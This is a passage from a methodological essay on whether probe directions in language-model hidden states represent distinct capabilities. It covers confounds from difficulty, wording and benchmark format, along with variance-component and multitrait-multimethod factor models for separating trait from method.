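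The clearest agreement is among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test recall but also all ask short, open questions. Ying's definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements are even more alike in format. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all four sets and used the same methods to make true statements false, such as adding "not", and the researchers presented each statement as the reply to "Please tell me a fact." Probes could transfer well among these sets because of how the falsehoods were made. The ethical statements are a stronger check because they come from an older dataset and use a different prompt, and the probes also transferred to them. The ARC direction failed on written TriviaQA answers, one of the few cases where the format changed substantially.

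*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* tests whether hidden states distinguish tasks that require knowledge from tasks that require reasoning, which comes closer to testing the capabilities themselves.

In this 2026 paper, the researchers trained probes on some tasks and tested them on tasks left out of training. Across five models, the macro-F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over the two classes) was 0.78 to 0.81. To compare this with chance, they repeated the analysis for all 12,870 ways of dividing 16 tasks into two groups of eight. The real division did better than almost all of them.

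The prompts alone were nearly as informative as the hidden states. A classifier that used only short sequences of characters reached 0.768, and one that used words and word pairs reached 0.701, so the hidden states improved on the better text classifier by only 0.01 to 0.04. A probe could therefore pass this test by recognising how reasoning benchmarks are usually written, even on a benchmark it had never seen. The text classifiers' success does not show that the hidden states contain only this information, because knowledge and reasoning questions naturally differ in wording. The point in the network where the two groups of tasks differed most also varied across the three collections of prompts in all five models.

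## Do directions for different capabilities stay apart?

Two directions for mathematics, learned from different benchmarks, can agree closely without representing mathematics. Both may give high scores to hard problems, to questions the model is likely to get right, or to prompts full of numerals. If directions for coding or recall agree with the maths directions just as well, then what the maths directions share isn't specific to mathematics. Three of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements guard against this mistake by comparing different traits. Each alternative explanation for the agreement needs a separate comparison.

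| Rival | Why two maths directions would agree | Comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Both separate hard problems from easy ones | Difficulty directions from another subject, such as coding. The maths directions should agree more with each other than with these |
| General ability | Both predict success on any kind of question | Correctness directions for other capabilities. A maths direction should predict maths errors better than recall errors |
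| Vocabulary | Both respond to numerals and mathematical words | A classifier that uses only the text, and prompts that contain mathematical words but require no mathematics |

### When difficulty looks like mathematics

Difficulty is a serious alternative explanation because hidden states contain a lot of information about it. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. At the best layer and token position, the rank correlation between the predictions and how hard people found the problems reached 0.88 for competition maths and 0.81 for programming. For GSM8K, where difficulty ratings were based on language models' success rates, the best correlation was 0.58. Each dataset had its own probe, so these figures don't show whether maths difficulty and programming difficulty lie along the same direction.

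A difficulty signal can also pass a test of convergence. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models represent the difficulty of maths problems in a subspace that different languages share. A researcher who learned a maths direction in each of two languages might take the directions' agreement as evidence of a common capability, but difficulty alone could produce it.

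In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), probes could read difficulty at every layer but needed many directions, so removing one direction would not remove all the information about difficulty. Surface features of the text explained about half of the variance in the probes' readings, so difficulty and vocabulary are hard to separate.

A partial correlation gives a rough idea of how much agreement remains once difficulty is held constant. Suppose two maths directions give scores that correlate at 0.70 across a pool of items, and each set of scores correlates at 0.80 with rated difficulty. If difficulty were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The partial correlation is

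(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ᵈ*r*₂ᵈ) / √((1 − *r*₁ᵈ²)(1 − *r*₂ᵈ²)) = (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.17,

where *d* stands for difficulty. Most of the agreement has gone.

This correction is too weak if the ratings are noisy. Suppose the two directions share only difficulty, and each correlates with true difficulty at 0.80, so they correlate with each other at 0.64. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.80, each direction correlates with them at 0.80 × √0.80 = 0.72, and the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.26. A researcher could wrongly attribute this remaining correlation to mathematics. Comparing the maths directions with a coding direction is safer, because any difficulty the correction misses inflates the maths directions' correlations with the coding direction as well as with each other.

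Holding difficulty constant can also remove some of the variation that an arithmetic direction is supposed to track, because requiring more arithmetic usually makes a problem harder.

### How separate capabilities look in benchmark scores

Researchers have far more evidence about benchmark scores than about hidden states, and capabilities are hard to tell apart in those scores. Desai and colleagues sorted their 56 benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Seventeen cover four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, and 39 cover seven safety concepts. They set aside eight benchmarks whose scores were saturated or depended too much on output formatting.

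Model rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often correlated as strongly as rankings on two benchmarks for the same concept. Of the capability concepts, only summarization stood apart. Answers to individual items gave the same picture. Desai and colleagues used a model from test theory in which the probability that language model *j* answers item *i* correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ))),

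where *θ* is ability and *b* is difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every language model either one ability for both or a separate ability for each, and predicted held-out answers. Separate abilities raised the AUROC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, by 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and by 0.011 for mixed pairs. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark therefore need separate abilities no more than two reasoning benchmarks do.

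The largest gain, 0.062, was for pairs that combined refusal of harmful requests with over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other, and a single ability in this equation can't represent that inverse relationship. The gain could therefore come from one tendency to refuse, measured in opposite directions, so it doesn't necessarily show that the method can detect distinct concepts when they exist.

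#### Format and the BBQ benchmark

Desai and colleagues also tested whether sharing a format affects the correlation between benchmarks more than sharing a concept does. They took benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and regressed the correlation between each pair on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response judged by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a model or not, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept. The separate effects of format and concept are uncertain, because the benchmarks didn't cover every combination of the two and many free-response refusal benchmarks use a model as judge.

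Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give examples that point the other way in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks and used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among scores. Two question-answering benchmarks, GPQA and TriviaQA, belonged to different factors, while a summary-based task and a set of maths problems shared one. The team picked out these cases afterwards, whereas Desai and colleagues' regression covered every pair in their subset. Format evidently doesn't determine everything, but the examples can't show how much it matters on average.

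A benchmark's name can be misleading. BBQ, for example, is meant to measure social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because of a stereotype or because of poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that, ignoring signs, BBQ accuracy's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

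Part of that difference may arise because bias benchmarks often give conflicting results, which lowers the figure BBQ is compared against. Still, a correctness direction learned from BBQ could easily be a reasoning direction, and a researcher who relied on the benchmark's name would mistake it for a bias direction.

#### One factor or several

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that none of these comparisons controls for general ability. If stronger models do better at nearly everything, scores on benchmarks for different capabilities will correlate whatever the benchmarks measure.

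An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found some separation between capabilities in 29 models from the GPT-3 era. Scores on its 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and three factors, which the researchers called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. BBQ was among the tasks most strongly linked to the reasoning factor.

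Scores on all three factors rose with model size, and comprehension had the strongest correlation (0.70 with log size). Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50), which a single general ability would not predict. However, three of the four tasks most closely tied to the language-modelling factor use the same unusual score, the number of bits a model needs per byte of text, so the factor may reflect that scoring method rather than a capability. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly.

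Kearns found a more dominant general factor in a much larger leaderboard. Across 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and model size explained 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor. When Kearns subtracted the performance predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of why scores rise together.

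Kearns proposes a model in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, which in turn influence its scores. The largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns presents the loss of the dominant factor as an advantage of separating size from capability, but a version without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Both versions rescale the scores with a logistic curve, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of capabilities that appear in the data can depend on the units of the scores.

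The same uncertainty affects recent models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and in a three-factor analysis the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure for 156 models, 75% of total variance, but its scores came from the same leaderboard operator, so it doesn't independently confirm Zhu's result.

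Release date explained about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered the factor's share of the variation by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for this change ran from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3. The usual rule for counting factors kept only one, so the four benchmarks of professional and tool-based work had no separate factor.

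Zhu got a different answer by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others, using either a single average or three factors. For the four work-related benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors instead reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with tree-based ones. The gain was about as large for the other eight benchmarks. Scores can therefore contain useful differences between capabilities that are too small to count as a second factor.

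Researchers can also control for general ability directly, as *AGC-Bench* (2026) did with a general factor for creativity. The factor explained 81.5% of the variance across six creative domains in 83 models, and it persisted after the researchers held performance on fluid-reasoning tests constant. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole factor, though the factor could still include general ability that the tests missed.

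### Rising together across models, separate within one

We can learn little about the directions inside any one model from a strong correlation across models. We can write model *j*'s arithmetic score as *s*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ and its recall score as *s*ⱼ + *v*ⱼ, where *s*ⱼ is everything that improves both, such as size and training data quality, and *u*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are specific to each capability. If *s* has a variance of 4 and the specific parts are independent with variances of 1, the scores correlate at 4/5 = 0.80 across models, close to Zhu's average.

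Within one model, *s*ⱼ is the same for every prompt, so it can't make the scores of two directions rise and fall together from one item to the next. Arithmetic and recall could have entirely separate directions in each of the 96 configurations and still produce Zhu's correlations.

Psychologists have had a version of this argument for over a century. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes a statistical general factor, which summarises correlations between tests, from a single mechanism that causes them. Thomson's sampling theory of 1916 accepts the first and denies the second. Suppose each test draws on a random selection from a large pool of small, independent processes, all equally important. If one test uses a share *p* of the pool and another uses a share *q*, they have *pq* of it in common, and their expected correlation is about

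*pq* / √(*pq*) = √(*pq*).

Two tests that each use 60% of the processes would correlate at 0.60, even though no process is used in every test. In hidden states, this might appear as many partly overlapping directions, with no general direction among them.

There is some evidence for separation at an even finer level. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave models a value, such as a colour, and a rule that derives a consequence from it. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the hidden states within one subspace switched the colour the model reported but left the derived consequence unchanged. Changing them within a second subspace switched the consequence but not the reported colour. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the subspace for reporting also switched the consequence 49% of the time. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon3.

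Reporting a colour and reasoning from it both use the same value, and a correct answer may require both. If these two uses can occupy different subspaces in one model, arithmetic and recall might too. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) predicts that disrupting the circuits for recall should impair recall but not reasoning, and vice versa.

### Eight kinds of request

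Choo and colleagues ran one of the better-designed tests of whether capabilities are separate in hidden states. Their eight classes are based on three properties, Source (outside information), Transformation (processing) and World Effect (action). For example, asking an assistant to work out an 18% tip and add the total to an expense report requires processing and an action, but no outside information.

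The training set has 200 requests from each class, so the three properties are independent of one another. Detecting World Effect doesn't help a probe identify Transformation, because half of the requests that need processing also need an action.

To hold the topic fixed, the researchers built 210 scenario families from 25 domains, such as banking, flights and smart homes. For each family, GPT-5-mini wrote eight requests about the same broad scenario, one per class. A family about hotel bookings contains every combination of properties, so the word "hotel" doesn't help predict any of them. All eight requests in a family went into the same split, and five domains appeared only in the family-based test data.

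#### What the test requests have in common with training

Unlike the families, the other half of the 1,600 training requests does not separate capability from benchmark style. Each of the four classes that require no action came mainly from a different benchmark: TriviaQA for plain facts, GSM8K for calculation, FreshQA for changing facts and Spider for database questions. Within this half, a probe could learn the style of GSM8K instead of the need for processing.

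Choo and colleagues therefore also tested on new benchmarks, replacing these four with SimpleQA, MATH, RealTimeQA and WikiSQL. This is a useful check, but the new benchmarks supplied only 200 of the 920 test requests. The other 720 came from the scenario families and have the same author as much of the training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three properties right for 865 of the 920 requests (94.0%). Accuracy on the new benchmarks could therefore be anywhere from 72.5%, if all 55 errors fell there, to 100%, if none did. The replacements also resemble the originals. For example, SimpleQA and TriviaQA both consist of short factual questions.

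In the same model, the three probes had accuracies of 97.3%, 97.3% and 99.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would be right 93.9% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. So an error on one property doesn't seem to make errors on the others more likely, which is consistent with separate signals.

The researchers also report cosines of 0.016, −0.009 and −0.030 between the three probes' weight vectors. These add little evidence that the directions are separate, because plain cosines can be near zero even between probes that transfer. The probes also come from different layers (7, 14 and 16). A stronger test would apply the Source probe to the Transformation labels at one layer and check whether its AUROC is close to 0.5.

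#### When the wording misleads

The misleading requests test the role of vocabulary more directly. The Llama probes were right about the property that each request's wording obscures 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the best text-only methods, though the advantage was uneven.

| Property under test | Requests | Probe | Best text-only method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 72.7% | 64.9% |
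| Transformation | 70 | 67.1% | 55.7% |
| World Effect | 73 | 97.3% | 79.5% |

With so few requests, each percentage for Source and Transformation has a standard error of five to six points, so their leads of 8 and 11 points are only suggestive. The 18-point lead for World Effect is much clearer, but World Effect is also the property defined most closely by wording. Choo and colleagues label it by a request's literal verb, so "find a hotel" counts as observation even if the user means to book one. A probe that correctly identified the main verb would therefore do very well.

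The study is evidence that requirement directions can stay apart when the topic is fixed. Its labels describe only what a request calls for, so it doesn't show that the model has separate capabilities corresponding to these directions.

### How much the text alone gives away

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier is informative only if the researcher knows how much room there was for improvement. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is the best score available from a chosen set of simple inputs, such as counts of words and short strings of characters. The ceiling is the best score available from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe with score *R* recovers

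(*R* − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

of it. Where the ceiling is unknown, Garg sets it to 1, which can only make this share smaller.

Garg applied the method to a well-known set of truth probes. Two datasets compare numbers, and their labels follow from how the numbers are worded. A text-only classifier had an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 on them. A truth probe trained and tested on those datasets could hardly do better, so its success there is almost no evidence that it detects truth.

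Transfer tests were much more informative. When Garg trained the text classifier on the two number datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 0.49. The published truth probes reached 0.97 on the same test, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier and perfect accuracy. Probes trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations reached 0.96 to 0.99, against a floor of 0.50. The truth probes therefore detect something that carries over from numbers and cities to translations, unlike wording learned from those datasets.

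The same calculation puts other results on a common scale, although their metrics differ. The last row uses the probes that separated knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks in the previous section.

| What the probe predicts | Floor from text | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, from numbers to translations (Garg) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
| A user's age, gender, education or status (Garg) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Too little headroom to tell |
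| All three requirements, main test (Choo and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 57% |
| All three requirements, misleading wording (Choo and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.60 | 36% |
| Knowledge or reasoning, on new tasks | 0.77 | 0.78–0.81 | 5–18% |

Choo and colleagues' probes beat the text-only methods by 22 points on misleading requests and by 8 points on the main test, but the larger lead is a smaller share of the possible improvement over those methods. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests to contain a false cue, so the text-only methods were bound to do badly, which left the probes a lot of room to improve on them.

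A floor also helps to interpret a probe whose score drops on new data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can both be calculated exactly. When the simulated data changed, a probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of headroom rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the new data was less informative, not because the model's representation was worse. A capability probe could likewise score lower on a new benchmark because the benchmark's prompts don't make clear which capability they require.

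A hidden state is computed from the prompt, so it can't contain more information about a label than the prompt does, and a powerful enough text classifier could match any probe. The floor therefore has to use simple features, and the result depends on which ones. For capabilities, the most useful floor would come from a text classifier trained on one benchmark or format and tested on another, because it would measure only the vocabulary the two share.

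### Overlap needs a comparison

Even a strong overlap between directions from different domains can mean less than it seems to. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for a persona, meaning a representation of what sort of character is speaking. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, differences in its hidden states had to come from the description.

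For each of four domains, Nadaf summarised these differences in a subspace of four dimensions. If *U* and *V* are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

‖*U*ᵀ*V*‖² / *k*,

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries and *k* is the number of dimensions. This is the average squared cosine of the angles between the subspaces. For random subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, it averages 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

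The persona subspaces overlapped across domains at 0.513, which is 657 times the random value. Style subspaces that Nadaf built in the same way, from the same number of contrasts, overlapped even more, at 0.801. A formal or casual manner looks much the same in medicine as in computer code, so it carries over between domains more easily than the persona does. Ranking properties by their overlap across domains would therefore make style look like the better-established trait.

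Nadaf therefore measured how much the persona overlaps with style. Combining the domains gave one eight-dimensional subspace each for persona, style and topic. The persona subspace's overlap was 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, both below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance. About 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. Random subspaces of this size would overlap at about 0.0016, so persona and style still overlap more than 100 times as much as chance. But almost any two subspaces built from real text may overlap more than random ones, so a random baseline is a poor standard for discriminant validity.

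The comparison is not quite a multitrait-multimethod test. The 0.513 comes from four-dimensional subspaces for single domains, and the 0.182 from eight-dimensional subspaces that combine domains. Meeting Campbell and Fiske's harder requirement would mean comparing persona with style within one domain, where shared subject matter could raise their overlap. The results also come from a single model.

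A study of arithmetic could use the same approach by writing a formal and a casual version of each problem and building a style subspace from the differences. This subspace would need the same number of prompts and dimensions as the arithmetic subspaces. If arithmetic subspaces from two benchmarks overlapped at 0.5, the researcher could check whether either one overlaps nearly as much with the style or logical inference subspace from its own benchmark.

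## Estimating how much of a direction is method

A researcher who finds that her arithmetic direction overlaps with a style subspace still doesn't know how much of the direction's behaviour is due to style. She can find out by scoring a crossed set of items and dividing the variance of the direction's scores into parts. Psychologists do this with generalizability theory, a way to estimate how well a score from one set of conditions would generalize to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models that rate language learners' responses, and the same calculations work for scores from a direction.

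### Dividing up the variance of a score

Suppose she has items for arithmetic, logical inference and recall in each of four benchmark styles, with 50 items per combination, and projects the hidden states of all 600 onto one direction. The score of item *k*, which calls for capability *i* in style *j*, is

*s*ᵢⱼₖ = *μ* + *c*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼₖ.

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *c* is the effect of the capability, *m* is the effect of the method, *g* is their interaction, and *e* is whatever is specific to the item.

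The earlier model had terms only for subject and format, and this one adds their interaction. Suppose the direction gives multiple-choice arithmetic an average score of 4 and multiple-choice logic an average of 0, but gives both an average of 2 on free-answer questions. Averaged over formats, arithmetic scores two points higher than logic, and the two formats have the same average. But the gap between arithmetic and logic is four points in multiple choice and zero in free answers. A large interaction means that the language model represents the capability differently in each format, or that the direction captures only one format's version of it.

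To estimate the four variances, she computes a mean square (a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom) for each part of the score. She then sets each mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variances. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses this procedure to separate a model's preferences from the instrument that measures them. The equations below are for *a* capabilities, *b* methods and *n* items per combination, and they use invented mean squares.

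| Part of the score | Expected mean square | Observed | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | *σ*ᵉ² + *nσ*ᶜᵐ² + *nbσ*ᶜ² | 501 | (501 − 101)/200 = 2 |
| Method | *σ*ᵉ² + *nσ*ᶜᵐ² + *naσ*ᵐ² | 851 | (851 − 101)/150 = 5 |
| Interaction | *σ*ᵉ² + *nσ*ᶜᵐ² | 101 | (101 − 1)/50 = 2 |
| Item residual | *σ*ᵉ² | 1 | 1 |

The total is 10, so capability accounts for 20% of the variance and method for 50%. These shares depend on the benchmark styles she chose, and four very similar styles would have made the method share smaller.

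An estimate can be negative, for example when the interaction mean square is smaller than the residual mean square. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* sets negative estimates to zero and reports which ones they were, because they mean that the design could not separate the effect from noise. They are not evidence that the effect is absent.

#### How far the ranking carries over

A capability share of 20% sounds poor, but the direction may still rank the capabilities well. If every capability appears in the same styles, a style that raises all the scores by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the interaction and the residual can disturb it, so the consistency of the ranking is

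*σ*ᶜ² / (*σ*ᶜ² + *σ*ᶜᵐ²/*b* + *σ*ᵉ²/(*bn*)).

With many items per combination, the last term is close to zero. Consistency is then 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50 with one benchmark style and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.80 with four.

The method effect does matter if someone applies a fixed cut-off, such as a monitor that flags every prompt with a score above 3. A style that raises all the scores will trigger the monitor whatever the prompt requires. If the method effect counts as error, the figure is 2/(2 + 1.25 + 0.5), or about 0.53, for four styles and 2/9, or about 0.22, for one.

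The same 0.22 applies to rankings when each capability has its own benchmark, because the effects of style then can't be separated from those of capability. Reaching 0.80 would take 14 unrelated benchmarks per capability, compared with four styles in the crossed design. With only one benchmark per capability, the researcher couldn't calculate the 0.22.

Checking reliability within one benchmark does not reveal the problem. In the example, the capability averages from a single style would have a reliability of 4/(4 + 0.02) = 0.995, because the interaction is the same for every item in that style. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same point about repeated ratings, which support conclusions only about the prompt and model that produced them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a model scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. The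 coefficient was 1.000, and it would have been the same for a bad judge.

#### Which methods the answer is about

These calculations treat the four styles as a sample from a larger set. A researcher who cares only about those four can treat them as fixed, and the interaction then counts as real variation instead of error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) discusses both treatments for two writing tasks in automated essay scoring. In the invented example, the consistency over four fixed styles would be almost 1. That result is valid for those four styles, but it gives no reason to expect the direction to work in a fifth.

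Four styles are also a very small sample. If the style effects are normally distributed and we treat the interaction mean square as known, the 95% interval for the method variance, estimated at 5, runs from about 1 to 78, and adding more items would barely narrow it.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) encountered this problem in real data, although its scores measure models' behaviour rather than their hidden states. It analysed safety scores for five models on four benchmarks, each with four scaffolds (the software that prompts and runs a model). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance, so a model's relative safety depended heavily on the benchmark. Three alternative analyses estimated the consistency of the ranking at 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, with confidence intervals that all included zero and extended to at least 0.75.

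### Factor models for the whole matrix

The variance model describes one direction at a time. A researcher with nine directions, one for each combination of three capabilities and three formats, can also compute a matrix of the correlations among them. Psychologists usually analyse this kind of matrix with confirmatory factor analysis, specifying the factors in advance and estimating how strongly each measurement depends on them.

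#### Correlated traits and correlated methods

The most natural model has one factor for each trait and one for each method. The score from the direction for capability *i* in format *j* is

*Y*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ᵢⱼ*T*ᵢ + *γ*ᵢⱼ*M*ⱼ + *E*ᵢⱼ,

where *T* is the trait factor, *M* is the method factor, *E* is error, and *λ* and *γ* are the loadings, which give the strength of each dependence. Traits can correlate with each other, and so can methods, but traits do not correlate with methods. If all the variables have a variance of 1 before weighting, *λ*² is the trait's share of the variance and *γ*² is the method's.

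In principle this is exactly what the researcher wants, but the data may not determine the answer. Suppose all the directions have equal loadings, every pair of capabilities correlates at *φ* and every pair of formats at *ψ*. The average correlations in the earlier invented matrix, which were 0.60, 0.35 and 0.20, then give three equations:

- Same capability, different format: *λ*² + *γ*²*ψ* = 0.60
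- Same format, different capability: *λ*²*φ* + *γ*² = 0.35
- Neither in common: *λ*²*φ* + *γ*²*ψ* = 0.20

The model has four unknowns but only three averages to fit. If the formats are uncorrelated, the trait share is 60% and the method share is 15%. If the formats correlate at 0.5, the shares are 45% and 30%. Both solutions, and all those in between, reproduce the three averages exactly, so the model is statistically unidentified.

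Unequal loadings can make the model identified, but the estimates then depend on differences between loadings that may be small. Marsh and Bailey (1991), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted the model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 from simulated data. The model gave a usable solution for only 24% of the survey matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. It rarely worked with three traits and three methods, the usual minimum, but did much better with seven traits, four methods and large samples.

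In the other cases, the fitting procedure failed to converge or produced impossible values such as a negative variance. Sampling error can produce a negative variance. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives *γ*²(1 − *ψ*) = 0.15. If sampling error reduced the average for directions that share a format from 0.35 to 0.18, just below the average for directions that share nothing, the result would be −0.02, and *γ*² would have to be negative. In *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Brannick and Spector (1990) found estimation problems in 17 of 18 published matrices and showed in simulations that a trivial error in specifying one parameter can prevent convergence.

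#### Correlated uniquenesses

One way around these failures is to drop the method factors. In the correlated-uniqueness model,

*Y*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ᵢⱼ*T*ᵢ + *E*ᵢⱼ,

and the errors of measurements that share a method can correlate. Two traits and three methods are enough to identify it, according to TIBCO's *Example 14*, a page of statistical software documentation. In Marsh and Bailey's comparison, it gave usable solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones.

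This stability comes from assuming that different methods are uncorrelated. In the example above, the model would always return a trait share of 60% and a correlation of 0.33 between capabilities, even if the formats correlated at 0.5 and the true values were 45% and 0.11. The assumption would make directions for the same capability look too similar across formats, and different capabilities look too closely related.

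Conway, Lievens and colleagues (2004), in *Bias in the correlated uniqueness model for MTMM data*, simulated 3,600 matrices and found substantial bias when method loadings and method correlations were both high. Marsh and Bailey had found only small biases, but with lower loadings and correlations. In the published studies that Conway and colleagues reviewed, the median method loading was 0.48 and the median method correlation was 0.31. At those values, the correlated uniqueness model would mistakenly attribute about 0.07 (0.48² × 0.31) of each direction's variance to the trait.

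Formats that share features, such as multiple choice and yes/no verification, are likely to correlate too. The model also doesn't separate random error from stable method effects, so it doesn't directly estimate how much of a direction is method.

#### One method as the reference

Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, proposed keeping the method factors but using one fewer than the number of methods. The researcher chooses a reference method, such as free answers, and the model becomes

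*Y*ᵢᵣ = *T*ᵢᵣ + *E*ᵢᵣ for the reference method *r*, and

*Y*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ᵢⱼ*T*ᵢᵣ + *γ*ᵢⱼ*M*ⱼ + *E*ᵢⱼ for every other method,

leaving out constants. The trait factor is now the error-free score under the reference method, so "arithmetic" means arithmetic as measured by free answers. A method factor is the part of another format's error-free scores that the reference scores cannot predict. Because it is what remains after a regression, it has to be uncorrelated with the trait.

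Eid divides each measurement's error-free variance into consistency, the share that the reference predicts, and method specificity, the rest. In the invented matrix, multiple-choice and free-answer arithmetic correlate at 0.62 and have reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.84, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.73. For this pair, consistency is 0.73² = 0.53 and method specificity is 0.47. But anything specific to free answers also lowers the correlation, so we can't attribute all of the 0.47 to multiple choice.

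The choice of reference can change the results. Eid fitted the model to ratings of 80 managers by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The model fit best with self-ratings as the reference, but the fit was also acceptable with either of the other two. *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* recommends using the method that the researcher trusts most, or the one that differs most from the others, as the reference. Free answers are a reasonable reference for language models because the prompt contains no candidate answers.

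Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015) argue in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* that the right model depends on how the researcher selected the methods. Random paraphrases of an instruction are interchangeable, so each can have its own factor, with equal loadings and no correlations between the factors. Multiple choice and free answers differ in structure, so they call for a reference method. When Geiser and colleagues instead gave every structurally different method its own factor in simulations, one of the factors became unstable more often, and the usual measures of fit often failed to reveal the mistake. If the free-answer factor collapsed in this way, the supposedly general arithmetic factor would become specific to free-answer arithmetic without the researcher having chosen that.

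| Model | How it represents method | Smallest design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits, correlated methods | One factor per method | Usually three traits and three methods | Often fails to converge or gives negative variances |
| Correlated uniquenesses | Correlated errors within a method | Two traits and three methods | Overstates trait variance when methods correlate |
| One method fewer | One factor per method except the reference | Three of one and two of the other, if the factors correlate | Results depend on the reference |

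With two capabilities and two formats, even Eid's model needs further restrictions, such as setting all the loadings to 1.

#### Interactions and the choice of model

All three models handle interactions between capability and method poorly. According to *Do method effects generalize across traits (and what if they don't)?*, most models with one measurement per combination of trait and method assume that a method's bias is perfectly correlated across traits, and give no way to test this. But multiple choice may well help with arithmetic, where a language model can rule out implausible numbers, and not with recall. Fitting several directions for each combination, on separate parts of the data, would allow a separate method factor for each capability.

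Schmitt and Stults (1986), in *Methodology Review*, suggest direct product models as another solution. These multiply the effects instead of adding them, so the correlation between two directions is the correlation between their capabilities times the correlation between their formats. In the invented matrix, the average correlations, corrected for reliability, are about 0.73 for directions that share only a capability, 0.42 for those that share only a format and 0.24 for those that share neither. A direct product model would predict 0.73 × 0.42 = 0.31 for directions that share neither.

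Psychologists have not settled on one of these models. Marsh and colleagues describe the version with correlated methods as a conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one. For hidden states, it is better to start with the variance model, because it needs no iterative fitting and estimates the interaction directly. Researchers who also fit factor models should report how the trait share changes with the assumed correlation between formats.

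### Items and dimensions are not people

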